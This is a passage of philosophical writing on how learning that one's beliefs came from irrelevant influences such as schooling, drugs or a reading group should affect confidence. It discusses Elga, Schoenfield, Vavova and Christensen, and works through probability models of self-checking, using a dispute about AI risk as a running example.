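Some of White's cases help to test Elga's distinction. In one, a coin in a person's head decides each of her moral judgements. If she learned about it, she should obviously stop trusting those judgements, however strongly she felt them. Elga can explain this, since hardly anyone thinks tossing a coin is a good way to settle a moral question. The person would probably also catch herself in contradictions. If she considered the same ten questions on two days, with a new toss for each question each day, her chance of giving the same ten answers both times would be about one in a thousand.

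Now suppose the coin is outside her head and decides which school she goes to, where she learns a whole moral outlook. She no longer contradicts herself, and she can give reasons for everything she thinks. On Elga's view, she may have nothing to worry about. But suppose the two schools give opposite answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions. Exactly one school is right about each question, so before the toss she can expect to get 50 right. She could expect the same with the coin in her head, so becoming consistent has not made her more likely to be right.

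People may sometimes trust standards that they have by chance. In another of White's cases, people who reason against induction nearly adopt a child. They expect regular events to stop happening, so after a thousand sunrises they expect the sun not to rise. The child grows up elsewhere and later learns how close she came to thinking as they do. Hardly anyone would say that she should now be less sure that the sun will rise.

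Elga can say that the child has no evidence of having broken her standards, but the same was true of the girl whose school was chosen by a coin toss, and the girl's position looks much worse. Schechter can say more about this difference. The child can use natural selection to explain why people who trust induction tend to be right, while the girl can't yet explain why her school would have taught the true morality when the other school didn't.

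Even so, the child's explanation uses induction. If she compares results to settle the matter, she will find that induction has done far better. But this would not persuade the people who nearly adopted her, because by their standards, the fact that their method has failed every time so far is a strong reason to expect it to work next time.

### If both beliefs are rational

Perhaps people from different schools can disagree without either having made a mistake. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one conclusion. Schoenfield finds the alternative hard to believe because it implies, for example, that a person must see an exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before she can rationally believe that all ravens are black. On Schoenfield's version of permissivism, several sets of standards are rational. A person who follows her own standards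 isn't believing arbitrarily, because she expects them to lead her to the truth more often than the others would.

Schoenfield then asks why learning about an influence should ever make people less confident, starting with an easy case. You solve a logic problem, then learn that your teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to spike your coffee with a drug that makes people reason badly. You should now be less sure of your answer, and Schoenfield considers two principles that could explain why. Both have you set aside the reasoning in question and ask how likely it was to go wrong, though what exactly to set aside is a large question of its own. On *Rational Independence*, you should lose confidence if there was a significant chance that you would reach an irrational belief, and on *Truth Independence*, if there was a significant chance that you would reach a false one.

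Both principles give the right answer about the drug, but they disagree about a person who grew up in a religious community and would have become an atheist elsewhere. Suppose each community teaches rational standards, and each belief is rational by the standards of those who hold it. Then she would have reached a rational belief wherever she grew up, so Rational Independence gives her no reason to worry. But one of the two beliefs is false, so Truth Independence implies that she should lose confidence in hers.

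Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence by imagining a perfectly rational man who sits alone in a cave, uninfluenced by any community, and thinks about whether God exists. He decides that God exists, knowing that someone with the same evidence could rationally have decided the opposite. If he sets aside his reasoning and the standards behind it, he has no grounds for thinking that he picked the true answer from the two rational ones, so Truth Independence requires him to give up his belief too. The principle would rule out all such beliefs, even those with no irrelevant influence behind them, and a permissivist therefore has to reject it. Schoenfield concludes that an influence is no special cause for concern if it led someone to one rational belief rather than another.

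Someone who isn't already a permissivist may reject this argument and think that the man in the cave *should* be less confident. He knows that equally rational people would reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and his only reason to think he is the one who is right is that his own standards favour his answer. The argument also needs a strong form of permissivism, on which believing something and disbelieving it can both be rational. Tokhadze (2022) argues against this strong form in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, building on White's idea that if some evidence makes it rational for one person to believe a hypothesis, it does so for everyone.

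Schoenfield discusses an odd consequence of her view. A permissivist should refuse a pill that would replace her standards with other rational ones, because she doesn't expect the new ones to be as good at finding the truth, but she needn't worry if she learns that she took such a pill years ago. White presses the point with the example of a student who has no view about the analytic/synthetic distinction, knows that Oxford would rationally convince her of it, and gets a letter saying that Oxford has accepted her. White thinks it would be crazy for her to start believing in the distinction when she gets the letter. Schoenfield agrees, and says that the student needn't defer to her future self if that self will have different standards, just as an atheist needn't defer to a priest who knows the Bible better. Three years later, though, the student will be that future self, and on Schoenfield's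 view she may then be confident in the distinction.

Schoenfield's later paper, *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* (2023), makes it clearer why someone would refuse the pill. She says that a person regards a belief as arbitrarily formed when she thinks she would be just as likely to form it if it were false as if it were true. In one of her examples, one coin toss determines whether a wall is red or blue, and another determines which colour it looks. Suppose that you could stay at 50 per cent that the wall is red, or look at it and move to 80 per cent if it looks red and 20 per cent if it looks blue. One common way of scoring accuracy penalises you by the square of the distance between your probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the wall is red and 0 if it isn't. If you stay at 50 per cent, the penalty is certain to be 0.25. If you look, it is equally likely to be 0.04 or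 0.64, which averages 0.34, so you would do better not to look.

This explains why someone who wants true beliefs would avoid such a gamble beforehand. It doesn't settle what she should think if she has already taken it unknowingly. But if she wanted to be right, it is hard to see why learning that both possible results were rational should reassure her.

Vavova's more limited answer to the permissivist is that even if several sets of standards are rational, a person can still break her own, and learning about an influence can be evidence that she did. Only an extreme permissivist, who thinks that any belief is rational, could rule that out. Vavova adds that evidence of an influence might also be evidence that the belief is false, not just that it is irrational. Schoenfield agrees that people can break their own standards, which is why she worries more about Cohen than about the religious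 believer. Cohen already had standards when he arrived at Oxford, so his new view may conflict with them without his noticing. Someone who has been religious since childhood has built many of her other beliefs around her religion, which makes a conflict less likely.

Schoenfield says that someone who uses permissivism to keep a belief has to accept that the opposite belief is just as rational. So neither a believer nor a doubter who defends their view of AI this way can also dismiss the other side as irrational or hysterical.

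### The deepest influence

The main objection to Elga is that, on his view, the more an influence changes someone, the less she has to do in response. Suppose two students join a sect. One keeps her old standards but judges the leader's arguments too leniently because she likes him, while the other lets him teach her entirely new standards for telling good arguments from bad. When they learn what happened to them, Elga requires the first student to lose confidence because she broke her own standards, but lets the second stay as confident as before because she follows her new standards perfectly. This implies that a leader who wants his followers to stay loyal, and to be reasonable in doing so, should change their standards thoroughly.

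Schoenfield thinks childhood beliefs are safer because they fit so well with everything else the person believes. But if the person's upbringing supplied both the belief and most of the other beliefs it fits with, one would expect a good fit whether or not the belief is true.

Elga's best answer resembles Vavova's reply to Street. If the second student distrusts all her standards, she can't even conclude that the sect misled her. This is a serious point, and it does seem to protect the child who trusts induction. But it explains why the student may be unable to find her mistake, which is no evidence that she hasn't made one. The leader's doctrine surely isn't more likely to be true because he removed every standard that might have exposed him.

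An actual sect would also find it very hard to change all of its members' standards. They would still remember what they had for breakfast, count their money, expect unsupported objects to fall, and notice when a friend's story changed. The stories about Oxford and the sect are so puzzling partly because they treat a person as having either all of her standards or none of them, when she could use some to examine the others.

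### Standards that other standards can test

We can call a standard basic if a person cannot test it without relying on it. Trust in induction is the clearest example, and trust in memory is probably another, since anyone who checks her memory against a diary has to remember how to read. A standard is derived if she holds it, or could defend it, on the basis of other standards and some facts. A doctor's rule about how far to trust a certain blood test is derived, because it depends on how often the test has been right. Many standards are clearly one or the other, though the line between them may not be sharp.

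How much to trust long speculative arguments is a derived standard. Nobody can see directly whether such an argument deserves 70 per cent trust or 10 per cent. It deserves a lot of trust only if arguments of its kind have often turned out well, or if its steps are strong enough for the conclusion to survive a few mistakes, and people can investigate both.

Suppose the believer learned from her reading group to expect seven in ten arguments about unbuilt technologies to be right, and the doubter learned in his department to expect one in ten. Each holds this expectation about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier cases. They then find 40 old arguments of this kind and agree that 10 reached the right conclusion. Counting the ten cases she started with, the believer now has 17 successes in 50 and expects 34 per cent to be right. The doubter has 11 in 50 and expects 22 per cent. The gap between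 them has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 12. They narrowed it using only counting, memory and induction, which neither learned from colleagues.

Elga can accept all this. Schechter notes that even on Elga's view, a person can have reason to give up a standard that conflicts with more fundamental ones. If the believer kept assigning 70 per cent to such arguments after seeing the count, she would be breaking her own standards about how to learn from experience. So a case may look like Different Standards when one asks about speculative arguments, but turn out to be Same Standards when one asks about induction. Schechter's caution about fundamental rules doesn't apply here, because a person can doubt her rule about speculative arguments while fully trusting the rules she uses to test it.

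The test has to be of the standard in question. The believer can't infer from being good at chemistry and cooking that she is probably good at judging arguments about future machines. Schoenfield thinks that permissivists in particular can't always argue in this way. On her view, being rational doesn't explain why someone has standards that lead to the truth when other rational people have standards that don't. She thinks this is sheer luck, and that past luck is no reason to expect more luck.

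The old influence may also affect the choice of the 40 arguments. The reading group may have taught the believer that the failures were careless and that the argument about AI is nothing like them. The doubter's colleagues may have taught him to remember only the failures. But a view about which arguments are similar is another derived standard, and people can test it too. The believer can ask whether she would have called the failures careless before she knew that they failed. The doubter can ask whether he is equally suspicious of a long argument that advanced AI will be safe. Whoever answers no has found a breach of their own standards and should become less confident, even on Elga's view.

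## When one's own reasoning must be set aside

Anyone who checks whether an influence has misled them has to decide which of their beliefs they may use in the check. Vavova introduces the problem with an imaginary experiment called Primed. You watch a short video and then read some data about whether pet therapy helps elderly people with chronic illnesses, a subject you know nothing about. The data seem to you overwhelming evidence that it does, so you buy your grandmother a puppy even though she hates animals. The experimenters then email you to explain that they were studying priming, and that for half of the participants the video contained subliminal cues favouring one reading of the data. Every participant who saw the cues came to believe what they suggested, and thought the data gave compelling grounds for it. The experimenters can't tell you which half you were in.

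You can't reasonably infer that you were in the half that saw no cues just because you believe pet therapy is effective and remember data showing that it is. A participant who did see the cues would also remember compelling data, and would reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning.

There is nothing wrong with the experimenter saying "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" She knows that somebody could have primed her, but only in the way she knows that she could be adopted or part Canadian. The participant has learned that there is about a 50 per cent chance that she was primed. Vavova concludes that news of an influence should worry people when it makes a mistake probable, as the email does, but not when it only reminds them that mistakes are possible. The participant should worry more if the chance were 70 per cent, and less, but still somewhat, if it were 30 per cent.

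### Two principles

An independence principle requires people to assess their own reliability on a question without relying on the reasoning in doubt. To do this, they have to bracket a belief, which means setting it and the arguments for it aside while they assess whether they are likely to be wrong about it. Someone who brackets a belief has not given it up, and if the assessment goes well, she can take it back and be as sure of it as before.

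Vavova defends the Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim, she must revise her confidence in it accordingly, as far as she can. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the claim itself or on her arguments and evidence for it. "Mistaken" covers failures such as having a false belief, being irrational or being overconfident. "Accordingly" is deliberately vague, because nobody can correct for an influence without some idea of the direction in which it changed her beliefs. For example, someone who learns that she is too optimistic about the weather should become *more* confident that it will rain.

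The stronger No Independent Reason Principle, which Vavova rejects, requires a person to revise her belief to the extent that she lacks good independent reason to think she is not mistaken. If she has no independent reason either way, she must therefore lose confidence, whereas the first principle lets her keep it. The two principles are more exact versions of the two demands that Vavova said an evolutionary debunker might make.

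### Four versions of Cohen

Vavova applies the principles to several versions of Cohen's story. In one, Oxford and Harvard each hire a chef, and one chef sprinkles antidepressants on the food to cheer up the academics. The side effects include sleepiness, anxiety and false beliefs that no fact can change. Cohen doesn't know which university got which chef, and he can't tell from his symptoms, because tiredness and nervousness are common among philosophers everywhere. He is in the same position as the participant in Primed, and both principles require him to lose confidence. He is somewhat worse off than the participant, because he has no idea which of his beliefs the drug may have affected.

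Vavova thinks that the real Cohen should lose confidence too. He had no reason to think either university better at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind about that. Yet students at the two places came to opposite views of the analytic/synthetic distinction. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, something led at least one group astray, and when Cohen sets aside his own view, he has no reason to think it was the Harvard group. To stay confident, he would have to reason as the puppy owner did and argue that Harvard must have been the worse place to study the question, because the distinction is sound and Harvard would have taught him to deny it.

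In the third version, Quine was extremely charismatic, A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore, and Cohen knew that students tend to adopt the views of charismatic teachers. Cohen then has a reason to think that Harvard students were more likely to be swayed, and that reason doesn't depend on whether the distinction is sound. Vavova says he needn't revise his belief. He could even have learned about the effect of charisma in a psychology class at Oxford, because he sets aside only the part of his education that concerns the distinction.

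But the comparison with Harvard may reassure Cohen less than Vavova suggests. If Quine swayed nine students in ten and Ayer, though dull, swayed six, Cohen would know both that Harvard was worse and that he had probably been swayed himself. The evidence that he was swayed is also independent of whether the distinction is sound. So to keep his confidence, he needs Oxford's influence to have been fairly weak, not just weaker than Harvard's. On the No Independent Reason Principle, even fairly weak influence would not be enough, since it doesn't establish that he judged well.

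In the last version, everything Cohen believes rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he sets the distinction aside, he must set aside all his other beliefs too, and he has nothing left to judge his reliability by. He therefore has no good independent reason to think he is mistaken, so the Good Independent Reason Principle doesn't require him to change anything. But he also has no good independent reason to think he is right, so the No Independent Reason Principle requires him to lose confidence in everything.

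### White's case for trusting one's reasoning

White distrusts the idea of an independent check. He thinks worries like Cohen's depend on a demand that we judge whether a belief is true by something "independent of the reasoning" behind it. Sceptics have long made the same demand about all beliefs. If the demand is fair, hardly anyone knows anything, because nobody can check all their ways of forming beliefs at once. White prefers to say that it must sometimes be legitimate to "endorse our own reasoning from within".

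This looks less like cheating given his view that a reasoner's evidence is the premises she reasons from, not the fact that her conclusion seems right to her. Suppose a student proves that a certain number is prime and then hears that someone may have drugged her coffee. If her only evidence were that the proof seemed right, the news would leave her with very little. But she also has the premises, and they still entail the conclusion. A drugged student who wrote down nonsense feels the same but has no proof, so we can't assume that the two should believe the same thing just because neither can tell which one she is.

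The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out a consequence of a related idea, that people should be exactly as confident as their evidence warrants. Since 23 times 17 is 391, it is impossible to have evidence that it isn't. On this view, someone who has done the calculation correctly should stay certain of the answer whatever she learns about herself, even that she is drunk.

This is difficult to accept as advice, as an example with betting shows. Suppose a hundred people take part in Primed, 50 of them see the cues, and all hundred go home convinced. Each is so sure of the data that she bets nine pounds to win one that she saw no cues. Together they win 50 pounds and lose 450. Someone who thinks the premises are the evidence can reply that only the people who read the data properly had good reason to bet. That may be true, but no participant can use it to decide whether to bet, because they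 all think they read the data properly.

White claims only that reasoning from within must *sometimes* be acceptable, so he need not endorse those bets. Vavova answers that he reaches even this conclusion too quickly. The principles he considers all resemble the No Independent Reason Principle, which leads to general scepticism because nobody has an independent reason to think that she isn't a brain in a vat. The Good Independent Reason Principle doesn't lead to scepticism, because nobody has an independent reason to think that she *is* a brain in a vat either.

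Vavova seems right about this, and it removes White's main reason for resisting independent checks. Their views may also be closer than they appear, because Vavova's principle lets people trust their senses without first proving that their senses work, which is already a way of endorsing one's reasoning from within. She adds that they must stop once they have independent evidence of a particular error. The merits reply has to hold up at this second stage, because someone who has just learned that her view follows her friends' views now has some evidence against her own judgment.

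### What a person may still say for herself

Christensen's *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* (2018) defends independence principles with the example of a junior doctor who has been awake for 27 hours and has just worked out a dose. Even if his patient's chart does support this dose, it would be irrational for him to conclude from the chart that tiredness can't have affected him.

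But in some cases people seem entitled to trust their own answer. Suppose two friends work carefully through the same simple addition with pencils and calculators. One gets 17 and checks it several times, and then the other announces 13. The first friend had no reason beforehand to think she was better at arithmetic, yet she should stay fairly sure of 17. She seems to be dismissing 13 on the ground that the answer is 17, which an independence principle forbids.

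Christensen replies that she has a better reason. Two people who are sober, sincere and careful almost never get different answers to an easy sum after checking with a calculator. So something odd has probably happened with one of them, who may be joking, for example. She knows that she isn't joking and doesn't feel confused, so the odd one is more likely to be her friend. She could have worked this out before seeing the numbers. She relies on facts *about* her reasoning, such as how often she checked it, without assuming that the reasoning was correct.

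Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving offered a harder case. On a multiple-choice test that sometimes includes tempting wrong answers, you nearly choose C, then notice that getting C requires counting a 2 twice, and choose A. Your equally able friend picks C. It seems natural and legitimate to think that your friend counted the 2 twice, yet that explanation relies on your own mathematical reasoning.

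To check whether the mathematics entitles you to dismiss your friend, Christensen keeps it the same and changes the test. The new test has as many questions on which the correct answer looks like a trap as questions with real traps, and in past disputes of this kind your friend has been right as often as you. You have the same thought about the 2, and it explains your friend's supposed mistake just as precisely, but you can no longer dismiss her. So the mathematics can't have entitled you to dismiss her on the first test. You were entitled to because people who think they have spotted a trap on that test are usually right. This argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on which of two explanations feels more natural.

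The same distinction applies to the merits reply. Suppose the believer says that she read the main critics of the argument about AI, spent a month on it and gave up one version when she found a mistake. These are facts about how she reasoned, and she can cite them while setting the argument itself aside. If she adds that the argument is a good one, she is relying on the judgement in doubt. Likewise, the doubter can mention how carefully he read the argument, but not that it is obviously flawed. The only evidence left in the reply is how she went about her reasoning, and its weight depends on how often people who reason that way, and have such colleagues, turn out to be right.

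Going back over an argument may not remove a doubt about one's standards, because the same standards guide the second check. Han van Wietmarschen argued that when two people disagree after some quick reasoning, they have reason to doubt only the reasoning each did on that occasion. They should set that reasoning aside, but not the support that the evidence itself gives to the answer. Christensen objects that many doubts reach further. If a pilot's altimeter shows that she is high enough for her thinking to be impaired, she has reason to distrust any fuel calculation before she has even looked at the gauges. Similarly, someone whose reading group taught her to overrate a kind of argument has as much reason to distrust her future judgments of such arguments as her past ones.

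### Does bracketing discard evidence?

Thomas Kelly, a prominent critic of independence principles, thinks they make people ignore evidence they have. He imagines meeting a Holocaust denier who doesn't know much of the historical evidence. Kelly thinks it is legitimate to reason that this evidence strongly supports that the Holocaust happened, that the denier doesn't know it, and that his opinion is therefore worthless. An independence principle seems to forbid the first step in this reasoning.

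Christensen answers that nobody needs that step to dismiss the denier. Someone who has studied the history at college, or learned it at a Holocaust museum, can point out that she has used a reliable source and that he has used nothing comparable. Bracketing limits only what she uses to assess reliability, so once she has dismissed his opinion on that ground, she can cite the documents to show where he went wrong. If instead an equally good historian had studied the same documents and disagreed about some difficult point, she would have no such ground for dismissing the historian's opinion, and it would be dogmatic to say that the documents support her view.

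Kelly argues more generally that we can explain what is wrong with dogmatism without any independence principle. People should believe what their *total* evidence supports. When an expert tells someone that she is wrong, her total evidence now includes the expert's opinion and may no longer support her belief. If it doesn't, she has no basis for calling the expert mistaken, and she has reached this result without setting any evidence aside.

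Christensen compares two mathematics tests. On the first, the examiners have assigned the right answers at random to the letters A to E. Before reading question 8, you think its answer C, "15", has a 20 per cent chance of being right. Then you read the question, which asks for 2.5 times the difference between 9 and 3, and you become almost certain that C is right. The second test has the same question with a blank for the answer. You write 15, and then learn that someone had given you a drug that makes people get four in five of these problems wrong while feeling clear-headed. Your confidence should now fall to about 20 per cent.

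Both tests give you a question that entails the answer 15 and a statistic that by itself would support 20 per cent confidence in that answer. The question outweighs the statistic on the first test, but the statistic outweighs the question on the second. Kelly's principle, "Use all your evidence", doesn't explain the difference, since you use all of it both times. Christensen explains it by saying that the drug gives you a reason not to rely fully on your reading of the question. He admits he hasn't ruled out every other explanation, but Kelly's principle clearly needs some addition, and a rule about independence is a natural one. Kelly's complaint would still be fair against anyone who set aside a body of evidence and never went back to it.

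### Is it only disagreement?

White also argues that news about one's background adds little because any force it has comes from disagreement. To separate the effects of background and disagreement, he compares two cases, Correlation and No Correlation, in which informed people disagree about some claim. In Correlation, their opinions vary with a factor such as where they studied, and in No Correlation they don't. If irrelevant influences were a separate worry, this pattern should make Correlation more worrying. White thinks it doesn't, because people in both cases face the same number of intelligent opponents.

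It is hard to say what difference the pattern should make, because it has two opposing effects. Suppose fifty Harvard graduates reject the distinction. If they worked it out separately, that is a lot of opposition, but if most of them took the view from Quine, it may amount to little more than one very good philosopher's opinion. That should comfort Cohen. But the pattern also suggests that his own view came from Oxford in the same way, and that his friends' agreement is worth less than he thought. Someone who had been counting the people on each side would have to give both groups less weight, so the evidence can change a good deal even though the number of opponents stays the same.

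Vavova grants that wherever there is an irrelevant influence there may also be disagreement, at least with the person one would otherwise have been. But she points out that this correlation would not show that disagreement is the source of the worry. Merely possible disagreement can't be the source without further explanation, since it is possible to disagree about anything, and the worry would then become general scepticism. She also thinks that evidence of disagreement and evidence of irrelevant influence often point to different kinds of error. If two people get different totals for a restaurant bill, one of them has probably made an arithmetic mistake, whereas a systematic bias is more likely when everyone from one school thinks alike.

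Her best cases involve no disagreement. Natural selection might have distorted our values even if, had it gone differently, it would have produced nothing more advanced than slugs, which have no opinions about value. Primed can make the same point. Suppose that pet therapy works and that all the participants, with or without cues, left believing so. Nobody would disagree, but the email would still give each of them a reason to be less sure. White could say that they should imagine someone who had seen cues pointing the other way. But they need to know about the cues before that imaginary person matters, so it seems simpler to say that the cues themselves worry them.

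If disagreement were the only problem, someone in a circle where everyone agrees could relax on finding that hardly any informed person disagrees with her. But if the problem is unreliability, she also has to ask how all those people came to agree.

### What exactly to set aside

Nobody has yet stated an independence principle precisely. Vavova says in a footnote that more needs saying about what counts as independent and how to set the rest aside. In a later paper, *Formulating Independence*, Christensen tries to state such a principle, starting with a deliberately artificial example. A reliable source tells Alicia that Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't, and that either Kayla was born in May or both Layla and Lola were. Alicia correctly deduces that Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was, and is 99 per cent sure of it. Then she learns that before she started, someone had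 slipped her a drug that makes people go wrong in 30 per cent of the problems of this kind that they feel sure about.

Christensen suggests that the drugged reasoner treat herself as a measuring device. She should ask how likely her conclusion is to be true, given that someone on this drug became very confident of it from those premises. She may not use the fact that the premises entail the conclusion when she answers. The answer is about 70 per cent, and her final confidence should reflect that.

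Christensen's first attempt at a rule told people to bracket "their reasoning", but this could mean just the reasoning Alicia did that afternoon, in which case she could still point out that the premises entail the conclusion. Bracketing the evidence would go too far. Suppose you and a friend get different answers when splitting a restaurant bill with three sevens on it, and you know that your friend is terrible with sevens. You should take that into account, but you can't if you have bracketed the bill. So he proposes bracketing only the direct *bearing* of the evidence on the answer. You may use the figures to judge who is likely to have made a mistake, but not to show that your total was right.

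This version can also deal with a puzzle by Andrew Moon. Boris knows that Cho is reliable. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Boris knows nothing else about Quinn, who then says that Peggy isn't there. Boris seems right to ignore Quinn, but his reason appears to be that Peggy *is* there, which is what Quinn denies. On Christensen's account, he can instead rely on the fact that a source he knows to be reliable told him something and warned him about someone who might deny it. Beliefs that people form in that way are usually true, whether or not Peggy is at the party.

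In large disputes, unlike the cases of sums, bills and parties, one often can't say which evidence bears on the answer. Christensen gives economics and philosophy as examples. He is inclined to set aside *all* the direct support for the disputed claim, but isn't confident that this will work. He suspects that the lack of a precise rule threatens independence principles more than any of the counterexamples do.

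The dispute about AI has the same difficulty. Suppose the believer's reading group taught her that advanced AI is dangerous, and also that software usually improves faster than experts expect and that long arguments deserve a good deal of trust. If she brackets only the argument about danger, she can still assess herself by the other two lessons, and she will probably pass. If she brackets everything that supports the danger, she loses much of what she knows about computers, which she may need to judge whether the group's members were competent. The doubter has the same choice, since his department taught him about engineering as well as science fiction. Christensen's remarks on the pilot suggest a partial answer. The pilot brackets whatever reasoning the altitude may have impaired, so the believer should bracket the lessons she has reason to think the group got wrong or taught one-sidedly,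 and may keep what it taught her about programming. But she has to use judgement to sort the lessons, and the group may have trained that judgement too.

The standard rule for updating probabilities also makes it hard to explain why a warning should lower anyone's confidence. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a draft from 2025, illustrates the difficulty with a pilot who must decide whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Suppose that before take-off she would put the probability at 90 per cent if the gauges gave certain readings. She would still say 90 per cent if she also supposed that she would be short of oxygen when she read them, because the state of her brain doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank. Under the standard rule, she should adopt in the air the probabilities she accepted on the ground for that situation. So when she reads those gauges and then hears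 that she is short of oxygen, she should stay at 90 per cent. But nearly everyone who writes in favour of independence thinks she should drop to about 50.

Ordinary instruments don't cause this trouble. A person can say in advance that if her colour vision is no better than chance, a wall's looking red to her won't make her any surer that it is red. The obvious remedy is to treat reasoning as an instrument too, which is roughly how Christensen treats Alicia. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this can't work as long as the pilot's doubt is about what her evidence makes it rational to believe. The paper ends by sketching a model in which she treats her reasoning as an instrument but has a different kind of doubt. If the argument is right, philosophers who agree that the pilot should lose confidence have been giving an incoherent account of why, but it doesn't follow that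 she should trust her calculations.

### When everything is in doubt

The pyramid is the most uncomfortable of Cohen's four cases. The Good Independent Reason Principle requires a person to revise when she can tell from beliefs outside the brackets that she has probably gone wrong. The more of her beliefs an influence has supplied, the fewer remain outside the brackets, so the less the principle can require of her. Elga's view that people need only worry about breaking their own standards had a similar result for the student whose sect leader taught her entirely new standards.

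Vavova defends the result by arguing that something counts as evidence only against a background of beliefs one takes for granted. If Cohen takes nothing for granted, he can't tell what his attendance at Oxford indicates, or even that he attended. Her principle covers only how to respond to signs of a particular error, so it leaves open whether his beliefs are justified and what to think about being wrong about everything. A thoroughly indoctrinated person therefore can't cite the principle as proof that she is reasonable, only as not requiring her to change her mind.

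The difficulty arises even if no one's beliefs form a perfect pyramid. Suppose a doubter's department taught him what to think about AI, which experts to respect and how often alarming predictions come true. If he sets aside only his conclusion about AI, he will still judge himself reliable by the other two lessons. If he sets aside all three, he is left with arithmetic, memory and ordinary good sense. He can use these to discover that something is wrong only if he also has suitable facts, such as a count of past predictions that his colleagues didn't select. Without such facts, he has no good independent reason for doubt, so the principle does not require him to revise his view, even though lacking them makes him no more reliable. The principle is therefore more useful for guiding someone who has already found a sign of error than for reassuring anyone.

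A stricter rule could require people to look for such facts whenever one influence has supplied both a conclusion and the standards for judging it. This rule would govern inquiry, but it would not settle how confident people should be in the meantime. Christensen tentatively suggests that everyone is entitled to some trust in herself before she has any evidence about her reliability, and that evidence can then raise or lower that trust. This would avoid general scepticism without letting the indoctrinated person keep all her confidence merely because she has nothing outside her doctrine to check it against. But he has not said how large the initial trust should be. If it is large, the indoctrinated person may keep most of her confidence, while a small amount would require people with ordinary upbringings to be much less confident than they are.

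## How much passing one's own check can show

A believer who rereads the argument about AI and still finds it convincing has some evidence that the argument is good. How much depends on whether she would have found it convincing even if it were bad. Her approval is no evidence if her reading group gave her standards that would have led her to approve the argument either way, but it may be strong evidence if the group had no effect on this judgement. She usually can't tell which is true, but she can use the probability of each to calculate how much her approval shows.

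An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the figures below concern whether the argument is sound, not whether the danger is real. Let *q* be the chance that the group shaped her standards so that this argument would pass whether or not it is sound. Suppose for simplicity that her check is otherwise perfect, and that *q* is the same for sound and unsound arguments.

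A sound argument is then certain to pass. An unsound one passes only if the group distorted her check, which has probability *q*. A pass is therefore 1/*q* times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one, so it multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1/*q*. If the believer began at even odds and *q* is 0.5, the odds become two to one, a probability of two thirds.

Imagine 200 readers in her position, 100 reading a sound argument and 100 reading an unsound one. All 100 readers of the sound argument approve it, and so do the 50 readers of the unsound argument who have distorted standards. So 150 readers say that they judged the argument on its merits and it passed, and 100 of them are right.

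If *q* is only 0.1, a pass raises her confidence from 50 per cent to 91. If *q* is 0.9, her confidence rises only to 53, and if *q* is 1, it doesn't change. The merits reply is therefore usually worth something. A critic who tells her "You would have believed it whatever it said" is making the strong claim that *q* is 1.

### Looking again, and asking someone else

If the 150 readers who approved the argument all reread it, the 50 with distorted standards approve it again, and so do the 100 who were right. However often they repeat this, 100 of the 150 are right, so rechecking with the same standards leaves the believer's chance of being right at two thirds.

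A second reader can do more for her if his standards come from people who had nothing to do with her reading group. Suppose he has the same *q*. An unsound argument then passes both checks only if both readers have distorted standards, which happens one time in four. If both approve, the odds that the argument is sound are four to one, a probability of 80 per cent. Approval from a third such reader would raise it to 89 per cent.

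A friend from the reading group is much less useful, because whatever distorted the believer's standards has probably distorted the friend's too. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the friend shares the distortion when the believer has it, an unsound argument gets past both of them 45 per cent of the time. The friend's approval then raises the probability that the argument is sound from 67 per cent to 69.

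Even an outsider helps less if the believer doesn't know how strong such influences are. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that they distort one check in ten or nine in ten. If the argument passes her own check, her confidence in it should still be 67 per cent, because the average rate of distortion is a half. If it also passes the outsider's check, her confidence should rise only to 71 per cent, not 80, because if such influences are strong, they have probably distorted both checks.

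Suppose that even a reader with undistorted standards gets one verdict in ten wrong. With *q* at 0.5, a sound argument now passes 95 per cent of the time and an unsound one 55 per cent, so a single pass raises the believer's confidence that the argument is sound from 50 per cent to about 63 per cent.

Rereading can help a little, because she may catch a slip. If slips on separate readings are unrelated, passing the argument twice brings her to 64 per cent, but passing it three times in a row brings her back to 63, and ten times in a row leaves her at only 57. The figure falls because a reader with undistorted standards would probably have rejected even a sound argument at least once in ten readings, so an unbroken run of passes makes it more likely that she would approve the argument regardless. People tend to repeat their slips, so the exact figures mean little. Still, having gone over an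 argument many times without a moment's doubt is weaker evidence for it than it sounds.

### Verdicts against the direction of an influence

In the cases so far, the influence has pushed the reader towards accepting the argument. The doubter's department pushed him towards rejecting it, which changes what his verdict shows. The table starts from even odds, with *q* at 0.5, and gives the probability that the argument is sound given one reader's verdict.

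| The influence may have shaped the reader to | Verdict | If the undistorted check is perfect | If it errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept the argument | accepts | 67% | 63% |
| accept the argument | rejects | 0% | 10% |
| reject the argument | accepts | 100% | 90% |
| reject the argument | rejects | 33% | 37% |

If the check is otherwise perfect, a verdict that goes against the influence is conclusive. When the doubter accepts the argument, his department can't have made him do it, so he must have judged it by undistorted standards. Likewise, if the believer rejected an argument that her friends love, that would show it is unsound. If ordinary mistakes are also possible, such verdicts are no longer conclusive, but they are still much stronger evidence than verdicts that go along with the influence. If the believer and the doubter both accept the argument, the probability that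 it is sound is about 94 per cent.

People seem to be more impressed by a critic who used to support the view, and the calculation shows why that can be sensible. But the rejection has to go against the critic's influences at the time. A believer who rejects the argument a year after joining a company where everybody laughs at it may simply have changed influences.

The number of people who checked the argument also matters. If 100 readers with undistorted standards check a sound argument and one in ten makes a mistake, ten will reject it. An opponent who quotes those ten but not the other 90 can make the argument look very bad, even if all ten favored it at first.

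### Where does *q* come from?

White rejects treating oneself as an instrument in this way because he counts the premises one reasoned from as evidence too. If the argument is sound and the believer followed it properly, she may be entitled to be much more than 67 per cent confident.

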